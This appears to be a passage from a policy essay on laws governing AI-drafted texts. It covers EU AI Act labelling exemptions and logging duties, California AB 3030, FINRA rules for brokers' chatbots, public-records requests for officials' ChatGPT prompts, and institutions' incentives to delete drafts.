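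The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have required departments to publish their AI policies and state whether they used safeguards such as planted errors and minimum editing requirements. Residents could have learned how a department checks its reports without needing to see anyone's case file. FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) shows that the bill passed the state Senate by 28 votes to none but didn't get through the House.

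### Exemptions for text that a person has reviewed

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires an institution to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if it publishes the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments passed in 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but did not change this date.

The duty doesn't apply if two conditions hold:

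1. The text has gone through human review or editorial control.
2. A person or an organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

A city must label flood warnings that a model posts on its website unchecked. If an employee reviews each warning and the city takes editorial responsibility, it can omit the label. The letter with the wrong appeal deadline would need no label even if nobody had reviewed it, because the office sent it to one person rather than publishing it. A separate part of Article 50 generally requires chatbot suppliers to design their systems so that users know they are dealing with an AI.

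California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, has a similar exemption for medical messages. When a clinic uses generative AI to write to patients about their health, the message must disclose this and explain how to reach a human. The law doesn't cover messages about appointments and bills, or any message that a licensed or certified health professional has "read and reviewed". This review exemption is stricter than the EU's because it specifies who must read the message, but neither law defines how thorough the review has to be.

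Both exemptions treat a reviewed draft as equivalent to text that a person wrote. That is reasonable for deciding who answers for the text, since the reviewer or the institution has taken responsibility for it, but review does not reliably show that the text is accurate. Doctors in the simulation by Biro and colleagues approved faulty replies that would have needed no label in California.

There are still good arguments for exempting text that a person has reviewed. The exemption gives institutions a reason to have someone read the text. If every message written with a model's help carried a warning, people would soon stop noticing the warnings, and a label on a carefully corrected text might make readers distrust it for no reason. The Vanderbilt case also showed that disclosing AI use can bring more criticism than silence.

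But an institution can use a hurried approval to claim the exemption and avoid the label. Regulators could reduce this problem by asking for evidence of the review. A December 2025 draft of the European Commission's voluntary code on labelling would have had publishers record who approved an exempt text and when. Article 50(4) requires no such record, so an institution accused of skipping the review may have only its employees' word that it took place.

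### Why the AI Act's logging duties miss most drafting tools

The AI Act has rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many systems used in hiring, education, credit scoring and public benefits. These systems must be able to record events automatically while they run. The supplier and the institution using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The 2026 amendments delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for most of the listed uses.

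A system's classification depends on its purpose. Software that assesses whether someone qualifies for benefits is high-risk. A tool that only writes the letter after a caseworker has decided probably isn't, even though a wrong date in the letter can cause the claimant to lose her chance to appeal. The Act also excludes some systems within the listed fields that perform a narrow procedural task or improve work a person has already finished, provided they don't profile people. An airline's customer-service chatbot and a company's press-release tool are normally outside the listed fields.

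If the benefits office's tool also recommended whether to stop payments, the office would have to keep logs, but these might not explain the letter. For most high-risk systems, the Act states the purposes of logging, such as identifying risks, but doesn't list the data to record, so a log of times and error codes could satisfy it without preserving the prompt or the draft. The logs may also be deleted after six months, before a claimant discovers the mistake.

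### Brokers' chatbots

Existing rules cover most of what American brokers' chatbots write. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, requires their communications to be fair and balanced and forbids false or misleading claims. In 2024 it confirmed that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. A broker therefore can't treat a chatbot's answer about a fund as less official than an employee's email.

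FINRA's supervision requirements depend partly on the audience. A written message sent to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is a retail communication, and a qualified supervisor generally has to approve it before use. Messages to 25 or fewer count as correspondence, which the firm can review afterwards by checking samples.

This distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot. Each answer goes to one customer, so it looks like correspondence. But if the chatbot gives 500 customers the same description of a fund in a week, that description looks more like an advertisement, which a supervisor should have approved first. A firm could reduce the risk by having the chatbot use approved text about products and send unusual questions to a person.

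A Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires brokers to keep copies of business communications for at least three years. These copies show an investigator the question put to a chatbot and its answer, but not necessarily the chatbot's hidden instructions or the documents it retrieved. FINRA has suggested that firms also log prompts and record which model version they used, which would make errors easier to trace.

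Since 2021, regulators have fined financial firms more than $2 billion for failing to keep business messages that staff sent through apps such as WhatsApp. A broker that deletes its chatbot's conversations therefore risks a penalty even if no customer has complained. Police departments in California face no comparable pressure to keep their drafts.

### Requests for officials' prompts

Freedom-of-information laws let the public request records that government bodies hold, and most apply regardless of what software created the record. In March 2025 *New Scientist* used the British law to obtain ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "quantum" meant. His department first refused to release his whole chat history because it mixed personal and official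 use, but released the official part when the magazine narrowed its request.

In 2025 Nate Sanford, a reporter for Cascade PBS and the radio station KNKX, received thousands of pages of ChatGPT records from two Washington State cities, Everett and Bellingham. Staff had used the chatbot to write social media posts, policy documents and replies to residents. Sanford also reported that a Bellingham employee had asked ChatGPT for contract requirements that would exclude a particular software company.

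That request is a strong argument for releasing prompts, because it revealed the purpose of finished requirements that might otherwise have looked neutral. Prompts can also show whether a mayor's letter reflects the mayor's instructions or a model's prediction of what a mayor would write.

Officials have reasonable objections to disclosing their chatbot prompts. People ask chatbots basic questions they might be embarrassed to ask a colleague, and a minister who expects those questions to appear in the press may stop asking them. Prompts may also include a resident's medical details or a confidential bid, which staff would have to remove from thousands of pages. British law allows departments to withhold some material on policy-making, personal data and frank advice, and to refuse requests that would cost too much. Washington State law protects preliminary drafts that express opinions or recommend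 policies, but generally only until the agency acts on them.

The case for release is strongest for prompts that shaped a text the institution issued. A prompt that produced a reply to a resident or a rule for bidders is part of how the government acted. Kyle's question about "quantum" does not help explain any government decision, so the public loses little if such questions stay private. Institutions could make the two kinds of prompts easier to separate by giving staff an official account for drafting and keeping personal details out of prompts where possible.

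Staff could evade records requests by using their own chatbot accounts, because a city can't easily find conversations it doesn't know about. Washington's Supreme Court held in 2015 that work messages on an employee's personal phone can be public records, and the same reasoning should apply to these accounts.

### The incentive to keep less

An institution that keeps its drafts may be creating evidence against itself. A saved log could show that a company had seen its chatbot give the same false answer fifty times, which would help a customer prove negligence or recklessness. If the company deletes conversations after a week, the customer's only evidence may be a screenshot.

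The law only weakly discourages deletion. American federal courts can penalise a party that loses electronic records it should have kept for a lawsuit, but the duty to keep them usually begins only when the party can foresee the suit. Routine deletion may remove a conversation before anyone complains. The courts reserve the harshest penalties, such as telling a jury to assume that the lost record was unfavourable, for a party that meant to deprive its opponent of the record. Criminal defendants face a similar obstacle, because the Supreme Court held in *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988) that police who fail to preserve potentially useful evidence violate due process only if they act in bad faith.

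Keeping few records can also hurt an institution. Air Canada lost its case partly because it offered no evidence of the care it had taken, and an officer wrongly accused of inventing a detail would want the AI draft to show where the detail came from. But when an institution chooses its retention settings, the benefits of keeping records are uncertain, while the cost of answering requests for them is easy to foresee. Institutions that expect frequent lawsuits may well decide to keep fewer records.

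A legal duty to keep records removes that choice for everyone it covers. Legislators can also make the records less risky to keep. Under California law, an AI draft isn't the officer's statement, so it is harder for a defence lawyer to present a detail the model invented as part of the officer's first account. The lawyer could still use the draft to show that the officer left the invented detail in the signed report.
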